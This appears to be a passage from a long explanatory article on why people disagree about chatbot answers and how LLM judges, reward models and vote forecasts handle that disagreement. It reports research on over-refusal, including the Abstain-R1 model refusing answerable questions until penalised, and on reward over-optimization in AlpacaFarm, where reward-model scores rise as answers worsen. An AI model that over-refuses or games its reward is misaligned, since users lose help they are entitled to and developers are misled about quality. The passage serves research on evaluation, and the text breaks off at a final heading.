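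The researchers then compared three conditions. In the first, neither the assistants nor the evaluators saw the context questions and answers. In the second, only the evaluators saw them. In the third, both did. The evaluators compared answers from three pairs of assistants. For each condition and assistant pair, three people judged each of 100 examples, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Five model judges also compared each pair of assistants on the full set of requests. The researchers assigned the human evaluators to conditions at random, so differences between the people in each group can't easily explain the results.

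Agreement here means the average share of evaluators who chose the most common verdict on an example, with a tie as one possible verdict.

| Assistants compared | Evaluators | No context | Only evaluators have context | Both have context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | Model judges | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
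| | Model judges | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| | Model judges | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Malaviya and colleagues summarize the gain as about 3 to 5 points for people and 3 to 10 for model judges. The only statistically significant human gain was larger, at 8.7 points for Claude and Llama when both sides had context. All the gains among model judges were significant, partly because there were far more examples.

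These percentages make agreement look stronger than it was. Three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would score 75% on this measure, because at least two of them always agree. If one vote in ten were a tie, they would score about 69%. Without context, the human evaluators therefore agreed about as much as they would have by chance. This is partly because the researchers chose assistants of similar quality, so many comparisons were close.

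Context also changed which assistant won. Without it, people preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. When both the assistants and the evaluators had context, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Gemma and Jamba also changed places. But both reversals appeared only when the assistants had written their answers with the context, so they may show that GPT-4o and Gemma are better at using it. When only the evaluators had context, all three of the model judges' rankings changed, but none of the three human rankings did.

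### Why people's agreement rose so little

Part of the explanation is that the model judges received different instructions as well as more information. When given context, they were also instructed to check each follow-up question and choose the answer that met more of the requirements. This is close to a scoring rule, and judges who apply the same rule will agree more often, whether or not it matches what users care about. The human evaluators also checked each requirement, but they then gave an overall preference, which could depend on other things.

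With context, the model judges also almost stopped declaring ties, which fell from 6–8% of their majority verdicts to less than 1%. Among people, ties became more common in most comparisons, and for Claude and Llama they rose from 4% to 20% when both sides had context. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that when both answers take the context into account well enough, people see little reason to prefer one, while model judges detect small differences.

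Supplying missing information also doesn't settle a comparison when both answers handle it equally well. If a user has high blood pressure and both answers ignore it, an evaluator still has to choose on other grounds. Malaviya and colleagues looked separately at examples where one answer met at least one more requirement than the other, and human agreement on these was 77% to 83%. They compare this with a baseline of 64% to 73%, but those numbers are identical to the model judges' agreement without context. Compared with the human figures, the gain is roughly 8 to 13 points, depending on how ties are treated. Even that may be too high, since people might have found these examples easier even without context.

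Some of the context was probably also of little use to evaluators. When 251 people checked the follow-up questions for a sample of 154 requests, they considered only about 76% of the questions important. Even important details could conflict. If one itinerary fits the budget and the other fits the preferred activities, an evaluator who knows both preferences still has to decide which matters more.

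Evaluators relied less on surface features such as tone, length and formatting when they had context. People and model judges explained their choices in writing, GPT-4o sorted the explanations, and the share based on these features was 5 to 7 percentage points lower with context. Some apparent differences in taste may therefore arise because evaluators have nothing more important to judge by. This makes the large share for verbosity in Zhang and colleagues' table harder to interpret, since some of those labelers may have judged by length because they didn't know what the user needed.

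### Same observations, different weights

Two people can see the same qualities in two answers and still disagree about which is better. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgeProfile* by asking seven people which of two answers they preferred overall, and then how the answers compared on two or three qualities, such as which was more specific or warmer. On 21 pairs of answers that had divided model judges, two raters agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time, but on the individual qualities 92.8% of the time.

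One user asked whether to buy a stand mixer with a tilting head or a lifting bowl. One answer briefly explained that the lifting bowl is sturdier. The other recommended the tilting head and told a story about a wrist covered in buttercream. All seven raters found the first answer more concise and the second more vivid, but they split three to three on which was better, with one abstention. They had not misread the answers, so correcting their perceptions would not have resolved the disagreement.

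This study is small. Cao and colleagues chose the pairs of answers because models had disagreed on them and the differences were easy to inspect, so the numbers don't show how often people disagree in this way. The raters gave their overall preference first, which may have influenced their later replies. The results also depend on the choice of qualities, since it is much easier to agree on which answer is shorter than on which is more accurate.

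The same researchers found a similar pattern among model judges, using 87 qualities and about 50,000 pairs. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 86% of the comparisons of individual qualities. But that figure includes only comparisons in which each judge stayed consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. Without this filter, agreement on qualities was no higher than overall agreement, at about 77% for both. When the judges preferred different answers, agreement was also much lower on some important qualities, such as factual accuracy, at 64%. "Same observations, different weights" therefore describes some disagreements well, but not all of them.

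Raters can also weigh the same qualities differently because a request is unclear. In another case, a user wrote only that they were going to watch *Batman Begins* the next day. One answer described the film, and the other wished the user a good time and asked about other plans. All the raters found the first more informative and the second warmer. Five preferred the warm answer and one preferred the informative answer, perhaps because they disagreed about whether the user wanted facts or a chat, which the user could have made clear in one sentence.

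### How much a question could remove

The narrowest estimate is from Zhang and colleagues, who found that in about a fifth of the diverging pairs they coded, the two answers were based on different readings of the request. Asking which reading was intended could help with those pairs, though labelers would still disagree on some of them for other reasons.

A much wider estimate would include disagreements over anything a user could specify, such as length, format and technical level. Zhang and colleagues write that over 75% of disagreements are influenced by factors like these or by underspecified requests. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, because when Malaviya and colleagues supplied such details, about nine per request, most of the disagreement remained.

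We can use their results to roughly estimate how much disagreement the added details removed. Without context, between 29% and 34% of the human votes differed from the most common verdict. Dissenting votes fell by 9% to 16% when only the evaluators received context, and by 10% to 26% when the assistants received it too. On the examples where one answer met more of the requirements, the dissenting share was about a third lower than on all examples without context.

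A single question to the user would probably remove less than this on a typical request, because it supplies one detail instead of nine and because Malaviya and colleagues tested only requests that three models had already judged to need context. But their context was invented, and much of it didn't help to choose between the two answers, so a question about the exact point on which the answers differ could remove more. Together, the two studies suggest that clarification could remove between a tenth and a quarter of the disagreement about assistants' answers, and more where the answers interpret the request differently. This range is very uncertain because the human samples were small. Most of the rest seems to come from mistakes in the answers, careless votes, and people who weigh the same qualities differently even when they know what the user asked for.

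## What does a single model judge do where people disagree?

Whatever mixture of unclear requests, tastes and mistakes lies behind a split vote, a model judge replaces the whole vote with one verdict. Suppose a judge is perfect by the usual standard, meaning that it always names the majority label. These are its verdicts on four pairs of answers, each of which 100 people have voted on:

| Vote | Judge's verdict | Matches the majority label? | Voters who disagree with the verdict |
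|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for A, 0 for B | A | Yes | 0 |
| 60 for A, 40 for B | A | Yes | 40 |
| 40 for A, 60 for B | B | Yes | 40 |
| 0 for A, 100 for B | B | Yes | 0 |

The judge's accuracy is 100%, but it outputs A both when people voted unanimously for A and when they split 60–40. Someone who saw only those two verdicts would guess correctly which pair had divided people half the time. A judge can therefore score perfectly even if it cannot tell a contested pair from a clear one.

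Scoring the judge against individual votes doesn't solve the problem. This judge agrees with 80% of the 400 votes, the highest score possible with one label per pair, because it always picks the majority label. If it chose B on the 60–40 pair, its score would fall to 75%. A judge that picks the majority label would also score 80% on four pairs that each split 80–20, so the score doesn't show where people disagree.

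A judge sometimes produces more information than its verdict contains. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, the judge scores each figure, and the higher score wins. The winner matched people's choices only about half the time when the two scores were less than two points apart, but 87% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. A developer who stores only the winner loses the margin between the scores. But a small margin can mean either that people are split or that the judge has missed a difference they all see.

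### Does a judge call a tie when people disagree?

A judge that can call ties could at least call one when people disagree about a pair. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using a standard judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The table shows how often the judge named a winner.

| Labelers' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
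| Most labelers called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferences diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Preferences diverged, with a significant preference on each side | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. But it called a tie on more than half of the pairs that most labelers considered tied. It apparently responded to how close the answers were, but not to whether people disagreed about them.

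On HelpSteer2, the judge did name a winner less often for diverging pairs. But the difference disappeared for pairs with significant preferences on both sides, where it matters most. The overall difference may also be due to chance. If the judge saw the same 500 test pairs per dataset that Zhang and colleagues used for their reward models, only about 120 of the HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging, which is too few to establish a seven-point gap.

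Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie wherever preferences are likely to diverge. This would only partly solve the problem, because a tie could then mean either that nobody sees much difference between the answers or that people strongly prefer opposite ones. Naming a winner can also be reasonable, for example when three of four labelers prefer that answer.

These tests date from the GPT-4o period, and some evidence suggests that newer models do better. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. One question was whether the opinion follows the text of the law or its purpose. Three law-trained people answered the same questions, and both they and the models could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say" instead of a side. Every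 model chose this option more often when the people had split two to one than when they had agreed, and more often still when all three had given different answers.

This result is weaker than it looks because there were only three options. When three people all gave different answers, one of them must have chosen "Hard to Say", so the models may have been matching that person's answer rather than detecting that the other two were opposed. Still, newer models express uncertainty more often on questions that divide people, at least when the developer gives them a way to record it.

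How often a judge reports a tie also depends on how the developer asks for the verdict. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs when it scored each one separately from 0 to 100, but called a tie in 3.9% when it compared them directly and could choose A, B or a tie. These rates differ 17-fold on the same pairs, so neither can be a good measure of how often people would disagree.

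Judges call more ties in some other tasks. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared passages by relevance to a search query and called ties on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs, with more ties when the passages were closer in relevance. As on MultiPref, these ties reflect similarity between the options. The judges' stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts, so asking a judge how sure it is may not recover the information missing from its verdict.

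Newer models also don't always match people better. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three datasets in which people had rated code or short descriptions of it. Each new model was closer to the median human rating than the original studies' best judge in at most four of nine comparisons.

The older judges' apparent lead over people on some contested items is no evidence that they handle disagreement better. For the code summaries with the most disagreement over content, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while people's agreement with one another was around zero. But these summaries were selected because those same raters had disagreed, which guarantees low agreement among the raters. When He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected summaries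 on which the remaining raters disagreed, that person had a similar lead.

### Whose preference does the verdict follow?

On a contested pair, the winner can depend on which judge the developer uses. Cao and colleagues describe 19 judges that split 11 to 8 over two answers about home workouts, although the judges with stable verdicts agreed on which answer was more specific and which was more insightful. They also estimated how much weight each judge gives to such qualities. A judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from a different half of the data, but weights varied considerably between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gives empathy more weight than correctness.

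Judges may also agree more with one group of people than with another. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had three open models judge samples of 2,500 pairs from MultiPref. On pairs where the judge's verdict didn't change with the order of the answers, all three agreed with the dataset's crowdworkers more than with its experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the pairs on which each group agreed internally. Jha suggests that the models may have learned from preference data supplied by crowdworkers, but hasn't tested this.

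Zhang and colleagues looked at sensitive requests on which labelers' preferences diverged. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, answers that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against those that didn't. A plain statement of inability to comply lost 71% of the time. An assistant that refuses briefly and plainly would therefore get a lower win rate, even though some of the labelers preferred that policy.

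### How do judges score clarifying questions?

A model judge may also give lower scores to an assistant that asks a question instead of answering. Zhang and colleagues took underspecified requests from CocoNot, a collection of requests that an assistant shouldn't simply fulfill. They used answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B that CocoNot's own evaluation had accepted. GPT-4o identified the answers that covered several readings and those that asked for clarification, and a judge scored each answer separately. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

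The gap is large, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many answers were in each group, and the two kinds of answers may have been replies to different requests. Without human scores for the same answers, we can't tell whether the judge scored clarifying questions too low or whether users would also rather get several interpretations of their request at once than another round of conversation.

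A second test used WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that a model judge scores. Zhang and colleagues read the 50 requests that one of their reward models had predicted to be the most divisive. Six of these were underspecified requests where one of the models had asked for clarification, and the clarifying reply lost in five of them. This is very weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin tossed six times would give five or more losses about 11% of the time. In 21 of the 50 requests, one answer complied and another refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. It is therefore plausible that this judge, at least, generally prefers direct answers.

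A newer result, from *CLAIM* (2026), points the other way. GPT-5 and human evaluators compared a model trained to clarify with several others on 100 examples. In both sets of judgments, the trained model won more often than it lost against most of the others, so GPT-5 evidently doesn't mark down every clarifying question. But the study aimed to compare how well models clarify, and some of the competing models also asked reasonable questions, so we still don't know whether GPT-5 would choose a question over a confident answer. To find out, someone would need to repeat Zhang and colleagues' test with current judges, having the judges compare both kinds of reply to the same request.

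Users seem to like being asked clarifying questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask them. Those who got questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones, so satisfaction overstates how much the questions helped. The participants saw the whole exchange, but a judge that scores only the first reply can account for a question's drawbacks and not its benefits, unless the preference labels take later turns into account.

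### What happens when verdicts become training data?

A common way to train a reward model is to assume that the chance of A beating B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B. This is called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The vote on the coffee pair was 7–3 for A. If the developer trains on all ten votes, the best fit to this pair is P = 0.7, a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If the developer has only the verdict A, the training penalty is −ln P, which keeps shrinking as the score difference grows. Training therefore pushes the two scores as far apart as the other pairs and the length of training allow, just as it would after a 10–0 vote. DPO relies on the same assumption.

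In practice, keeping all the votes doesn't solve this either. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on people's majority labels and, separately, on every individual vote. They then tested whether a small score difference between two answers was a sign of strongly diverging preferences. They measured the probability that a pair on which people diverge has a smaller score difference than a pair on which they agree, where 0.5 is chance. The Bradley–Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, whichever labels they were trained on. Training on every vote made the MultiPref model less decisive even on clear pairs, where its average probability for its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

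In *AlpacaFarm*, an early experiment, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) directly compared training on uniform and varied verdicts. They wanted a cheap way to test training methods with simulated labelers. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. But its labels were much too uniform. One GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 labels in about 10% of cases, compared with 35% for people.

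Dubois and colleagues therefore added two kinds of variation. They imitated differences between people with 13 simulated labelers, made from three OpenAI models with different prompts, including one told to prefer long answers and one told to prefer short ones. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate a person's own inconsistency. The 13 labelers raised the variation to 26%, and the flips raised it to 43%.

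This variation was supposed to reproduce over-optimization, in which an assistant's reward-model score keeps rising while its answers start to get worse. The assistant's win rate rose and then fell as training optimized the reward-model score further, both with human labels and with the 13 simulated labelers and label flips. With the single GPT-4 labeler, the win rate didn't fall, so a researcher who relied on that simulation would have concluded that much longer training was safe.

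The flips caused most of this effect. The 13 labelers without flips produced no decline, whereas GPT-4 with flips apparently did. Dubois and colleagues also chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that caused over-optimization, so the match with human data is partly by design. The experiment shows that inconsistent labels can damage a reward model, but not that a reward model needs several points of view. The result fits the older view of disagreement as noise quite well.

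The varied labels also trained a worse assistant. Human evaluators compared each assistant's answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Source of the preference labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 labeler | 50% |
| None (the assistant before preference training) | 44% |
| 13 simulated labelers with 25% flips | 43% |

Human labels worked best even though they varied much more than GPT-4's, so they may have contained something useful that GPT-4's lacked. But the same pool of crowdworkers supplied the labels and evaluated the results, which gave the assistant trained on those labels an advantage.

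When ChatGPT simulated a labeler, it sometimes replied "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences" even though the prompt told it to choose. Dubois and colleagues made it less likely to use words such as "Neither" and "Both" so that their software could extract a choice. The human labelers also had no tie option. They rated the preferred answer only "slightly better" in 18% of their choices, but training treated these the same as strong preferences.

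### Do assistants learn not to ask?

If judges mark down clarifying questions, assistants trained on their verdicts might learn to guess instead. The evidence supports parts of this explanation, but none of these studies tests all of it.

Rewards can change how often a model declines to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a model to decline unanswerable questions and then clarify. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model was best at declining and clarifying when it should, but it also refused many questions it could have answered. With a penalty, it answered more of them. These rewards depended on whether a question was answerable, however, not on a judge's preference between two replies.

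The behavior of existing models also fits the claim that model judges teach assistants not to ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested models on 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions and found that they recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. This doesn't show that model judges are the cause, since the models may have learned not to ask from human labelers who preferred direct answers, or from training examples in which an answer nearly always follows a request. To test the claim, researchers could train two copies of an assistant on the same requests, one with a judge that marks down clarifying questions and one with a judge that doesn't, and then count how often each copy asks. Until someone does this, the claim is a reasonable guess.

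### The case for a single verdict

A single verdict is often good enough, and it's cheap. In AlpacaFarm, 1,000 comparisons cost about $300 with people and $12 with the simulated labelers. For tasks with one right answer, the split may also not be worth recording. If three of ten labelers accept a wrong sum, a developer can learn something about the labelers from the 70–30 split, but nothing about the sum. A strong judge can be very accurate on such tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat a panel of nine judges and was right 95.5% of the time on RewardBench, a benchmark that designates one answer in each pair as better.

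Consistency is another advantage. AlpacaFarm's consistent GPT-4 labeler trained a better assistant than the varied labelers did. But judges can still be inconsistent. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the three judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. When only the output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on 47% of 500 pairs. A developer can reduce the effect of answer order by running every comparison in both orders, at twice the cost.

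A model judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found only a weak to moderate correlation (0.20 to 0.59) between how often a model repeats an answer and whether the answer is correct. Repetition was least informative for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

Single verdicts are easiest to defend when the developer needs only an average over many items. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by the experts' labels and then by the crowdworkers' labels, and the rankings were identical despite the disagreement over individual pairs. This was partly luck, because the models were fairly far apart. Jha estimates that switching between the two groups would change at least one model's rank 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten. Jha expects the disagreement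 to matter more in training a reward model, which uses the labels pair by pair, but hasn't tested this.

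## Can a model predict how people will disagree?

A developer can try to get a distribution of labels from one model. For the coffee pair, the output would be something like "70% of people would prefer A" instead of "A". If these predictions were accurate, developers could keep the savings from model labels and still learn which pairs people disagree about.

### Three ways to get a distribution from one model

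The developer can read the judge's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a score for every token it could write next. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If the next token is the verdict, and only "A" and "B" are possible, the formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B)/T))

where z_A and z_B are the scores of the two tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. If A's score is 3 higher than B's, P(A) is 95% at a temperature of 1, 82% at a temperature of 2, and practically 100% near 0.

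The developer can also sample the judge by sending it the same prompt many times and counting the verdicts. When the judge gives its verdict immediately, the counts just estimate the token probabilities. When it writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning can vary between runs and change the verdict.

Finally, the developer can ask the model what percentage of people would prefer A. Researchers call the reply a verbalized distribution. This method requires only one run, and the developer can also prompt the model to think about why people might disagree.

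### Uncertainty is not a forecast of disagreement

Token probabilities and repeated samples measure how strongly a model favors its own verdict, which can differ greatly from the share of people who would agree with it. Suppose a model can predict that people will split 7–3 over the coffee answers. If the prompt asks which answer most people prefer, the model should reply A every time, so its samples would show no disagreement. Conversely, a weak model might alternate between two results for a long sum even though everyone with a calculator gets the same answer.

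A judge's instability also depends on settings that have nothing to do with people. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 on the same answers reduced this from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. On ten of the pairs, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so some of the instability probably comes from a preference for whichever answer came first. Yagubyan had no human votes on these pairs, so the study can't show whether the judges were least stable where people disagree.

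Two other studies did compare a model's spread with people's, and both found a weak relationship. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the model's spread using token probabilities. It used 961 comparisons with more than one human vote from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. The spread of GPT-4o's probabilities had a correlation of 0.19 to 0.27 with the spread of the human votes. On the HelpSteer2 ratings, the correlation was 0.36 for correctness, 0.24 for helpfulness, and about zero for complexity and verbosity. On HelpSteer2's pairwise preferences, the study found no correlation, and the model's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers.

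When a model reasons before giving its verdict, its token probabilities become less informative about how divided people are. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring an MT-Bench answer, the average standard deviation of its score fell from 0.116 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model has already argued for one view by the time it gives the score, and the probabilities mostly reflect that argument. GPT-4o's probabilities on a nine-point scale also nearly always had a single peak, so a developer couldn't have used them to identify two opposed groups.

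In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested sampling by having four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each. The entropy of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model trained on the human labels. The small model's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers apparently drew the comments from the whole dataset, including the part it was trained on. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought GPT-5.4 mini's distributions slightly closer to people's, but its correlation stayed at about 0.21. The added randomness seems to have spread its answers generally rather than specifically on the comments that divide people.

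### Sixty ways of asking

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on predicting labelers' votes in five datasets of yes-or-no labels. One contains HelpSteer2's preferences between two chatbot answers, and another contains hate speech labels for posts from the social network Gab. The other three come from a collection of Reddit comments and record whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotions. Every item had at least four labels, because a single dissenter among three people may have clicked the wrong button.

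The design had 60 setups, made up of every combination of the following:

- five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training)
- three kinds of reasoning: an ordinary model answering immediately, the same model reasoning step by step first, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 family
- two ways of getting a distribution: asking for a percentage, or sampling ten answers
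- a prompt with or without five example items and their human votes

The R1 family gets its reasoning from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math and coding. The researchers included the labelers' original guidelines in the prompts and told the model to consider why people might disagree. Because of the cost, they didn't sample the largest models.

Ni and colleagues judged the forecasts by two measures. If a share p of the labelers said yes, the variance of the vote is p(1 − p), which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even split. The first measure is the correlation, across items, between this variance and the variance that the model's forecast implies. It shows whether the model can tell which items are contested. The second is the average distance between the actual share and the forecast share. Here are two imaginary forecasts for three pairs of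 answers, where the percentages are the share who prefer A:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Correlation of variances | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 70% | 50% | – | – |
| Forecast X | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Forecast Y | 60% | 70% | 80% | −0.91 | 0.20 |

Forecast X ranks the pairs correctly from clear to contested but gets the winner wrong on two of them. Forecast Y is closer to the real shares but ranks the clearest pair as the most contested, so it would mislead a developer looking for contested pairs.

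Asking for percentages worked much better than sampling. It won 95% of 120 matched comparisons on the correlation, and 98% on distance for contested items. But the sampling prompt asked for the label most people would choose, so a model that always predicted this label correctly would give the same answer all ten times. The result is good evidence against treating repeated votes as a forecast, but it doesn't show that every form of sampling is this poor. Sampling did better at predicting the majority label, where asking for percentages won only 28% of comparisons. A developer who chose between the two methods by their accuracy on majority labels would therefore choose sampling, which loses more of the disagreement.

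### Why reasoning models did worse on contested items

For each dataset, Ni and colleagues collected 200 contested items, on which at least two labelers dissented and the minority made up between a third and half of the vote. The reasoning models were closer than their ordinary counterparts to the human vote shares in only 18% of comparisons on these items, but in 62% on random samples.

Both results make sense if the reasoning models usually predict lopsided votes, since most randomly chosen items do have them. The researchers read the output for the 40 Gab posts on which DeepSeek's largest reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart differed most. The ordinary model predicted a more divided vote on 87.5% of them. The reasoning model tended to apply the guidelines as if all labelers would apply them the same way. For a post attacking "the left", it didn't count the left as a protected group,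 while the ordinary model predicted that people who identify with the left might find the post offensive.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. On contested items, ordinary models did better in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step than when they answered immediately. Making the reasoning models think longer changed little. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one right answer makes a model worse at representing several defensible ones. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models differ in other ways. For example, the four smaller R1 models learned by imitating the largest one's output rather than through the same reinforcement learning.

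Larger models were generally better forecasters, but size helped most with predicting the majority label, which improved in 87% of 30 settings. On contested items, the distance between the predicted and actual label distributions improved in only 57%, so developers can't count on scale alone to make models predict disagreement well.

### Can models foresee splits over chatbot answers?

The HelpSteer2 results matter most for model judges because they come from the task that judges do. For each dataset, the table compares the best of the models prompted to give percentages with the better of two small models that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares. Higher correlations and lower distances are better.

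| Dataset | Correlation, best prompted model | Correlation, small trained model | Distance on contested items, best prompted model | Distance on contested items, small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.09 |
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.25 |
| Positive emotions | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Negative emotions | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
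| Ambiguous emotions | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

(The ranges are there because two tables in the paper give these values in different orders.) The comparison favors the prompted models, since each of their figures is the best of 30 setups, chosen after the results were known.

On chatbot preferences, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23, from DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning. The forecasts therefore account for about 5% of the variation in how much people disagreed (0.23 squared). Suppose a developer has people recheck the 10% of pairs with the highest predicted disagreement. If predicted and actual disagreement both followed bell curves, about 18% of those pairs would be among the 10% that people disagreed on most, compared with 10% if the pairs were chosen at random. This would help somewhat in deciding where to spend a small labeling budget,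 but the developer would miss most of the contested pairs.

The small trained models have a low distance of 0.09 on contested chatbot pairs, but a model could get roughly the same result by always answering 50%. HelpSteer2 has at most five labelers per pair, so a contested pair must have split 2–2 or 3–2, and a constant forecast of 50% would be off by at most 0.1. The low distance and a correlation near zero together suggest that the small models learned to forecast a fairly even split for almost every pair. The prompted models did worse than the constant forecast on these pairs.

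Part of the difficulty is the small number of votes. If a population is evenly divided, four random labelers will be unanimous one time in eight, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. But the other datasets also have only a handful of votes on many items, and the small models reached correlations of up to 0.55 there. The models also had less training data on HelpSteer2, with 1,250 pairs instead of 2,000 items. Another explanation is that splits over chatbot answers depend more on who votes, which can't be predicted from the text. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on every vote were no better than chance at detecting diverging preferences.

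Including example votes in the prompt didn't help on HelpSteer2 either. With five examples, the forecasts were further from the human shares in all 15 comparisons, for both random and contested pairs. Examples usually improved forecasts on hate speech, so a developer would have to test them on each new task.

### Training judges to output distributions

These prompted models had no training in forecasting votes, so a natural next step is to provide it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability p that a person would prefer answer B. Their most successful method needs only one vote per pair. The vote y is 1 for B and 0 for A, and the judge receives the reward

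1 − (p − y)²

which statisticians know as a form of the Brier score. On the coffee pair, where 30% of people prefer B, a judge that states 0% earns 0.70 on average and one that states 50% earns 0.75. Stating the true share of 30% earns 0.79, the highest average possible. A judge can therefore learn to state shares although it never sees more than one vote on any pair. With the same number of votes, 50,000 pairs with one vote each produced better judges than 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, probably because the judge saw ten times as many different pairs.

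The trained version of Gemma 2 9B had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the untrained model when it reasoned and then stated a probability. But a much simpler correction, rescaling the token probabilities with one temperature learned from data, reduced the error to 0.084. Rescaling can make every verdict less confident, but it can't change which pairs the judge rates as more contested than others. Much of the improvement from training may therefore come from correcting overconfidence.

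A bigger limitation is that the votes in training and in this test came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues prompted with randomly chosen personas. The judge learned to predict how one model's answers vary across these personas. They also tested their judges on 1,000 pairs, each with votes from three human experts. Gemma matched the majority label 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But they didn't compare Gemma's probabilities with how the experts split, so the study doesn't show whether the judge can predict human disagreement.

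In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on the distribution of human labels. They measured the gap between the model's distribution and the human one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to a label that some people chose. For Qwen2.5 7B, training on distributions instead of majority labels reduced the gap from 0.74 to 0.23 on the inference dataset MNLI, but only from 0.83 to 0.68 on the chatbot preferences in MT-Bench.

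Even that smaller improvement doesn't seem to come from learning how people split. The full method also makes small changes to the human distributions during training, choosing those that most worsen the model's current fit, to keep it from fitting a few votes too closely. Without this step, the gap on MT-Bench was 0.83, the same as for training on majority labels. The likely reason is that MT-Bench has too few votes. By Wang and colleagues' count, it has 3,355 human judgments on 1,814 comparisons, or fewer than two per comparison, while MNLI has five per item. When a comparison has only one vote, its distribution is the same as its majority label, so there is no disagreement to learn. The weak result on chatbot preferences therefore reflects the available data more than the method.

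### Explanations and newer models

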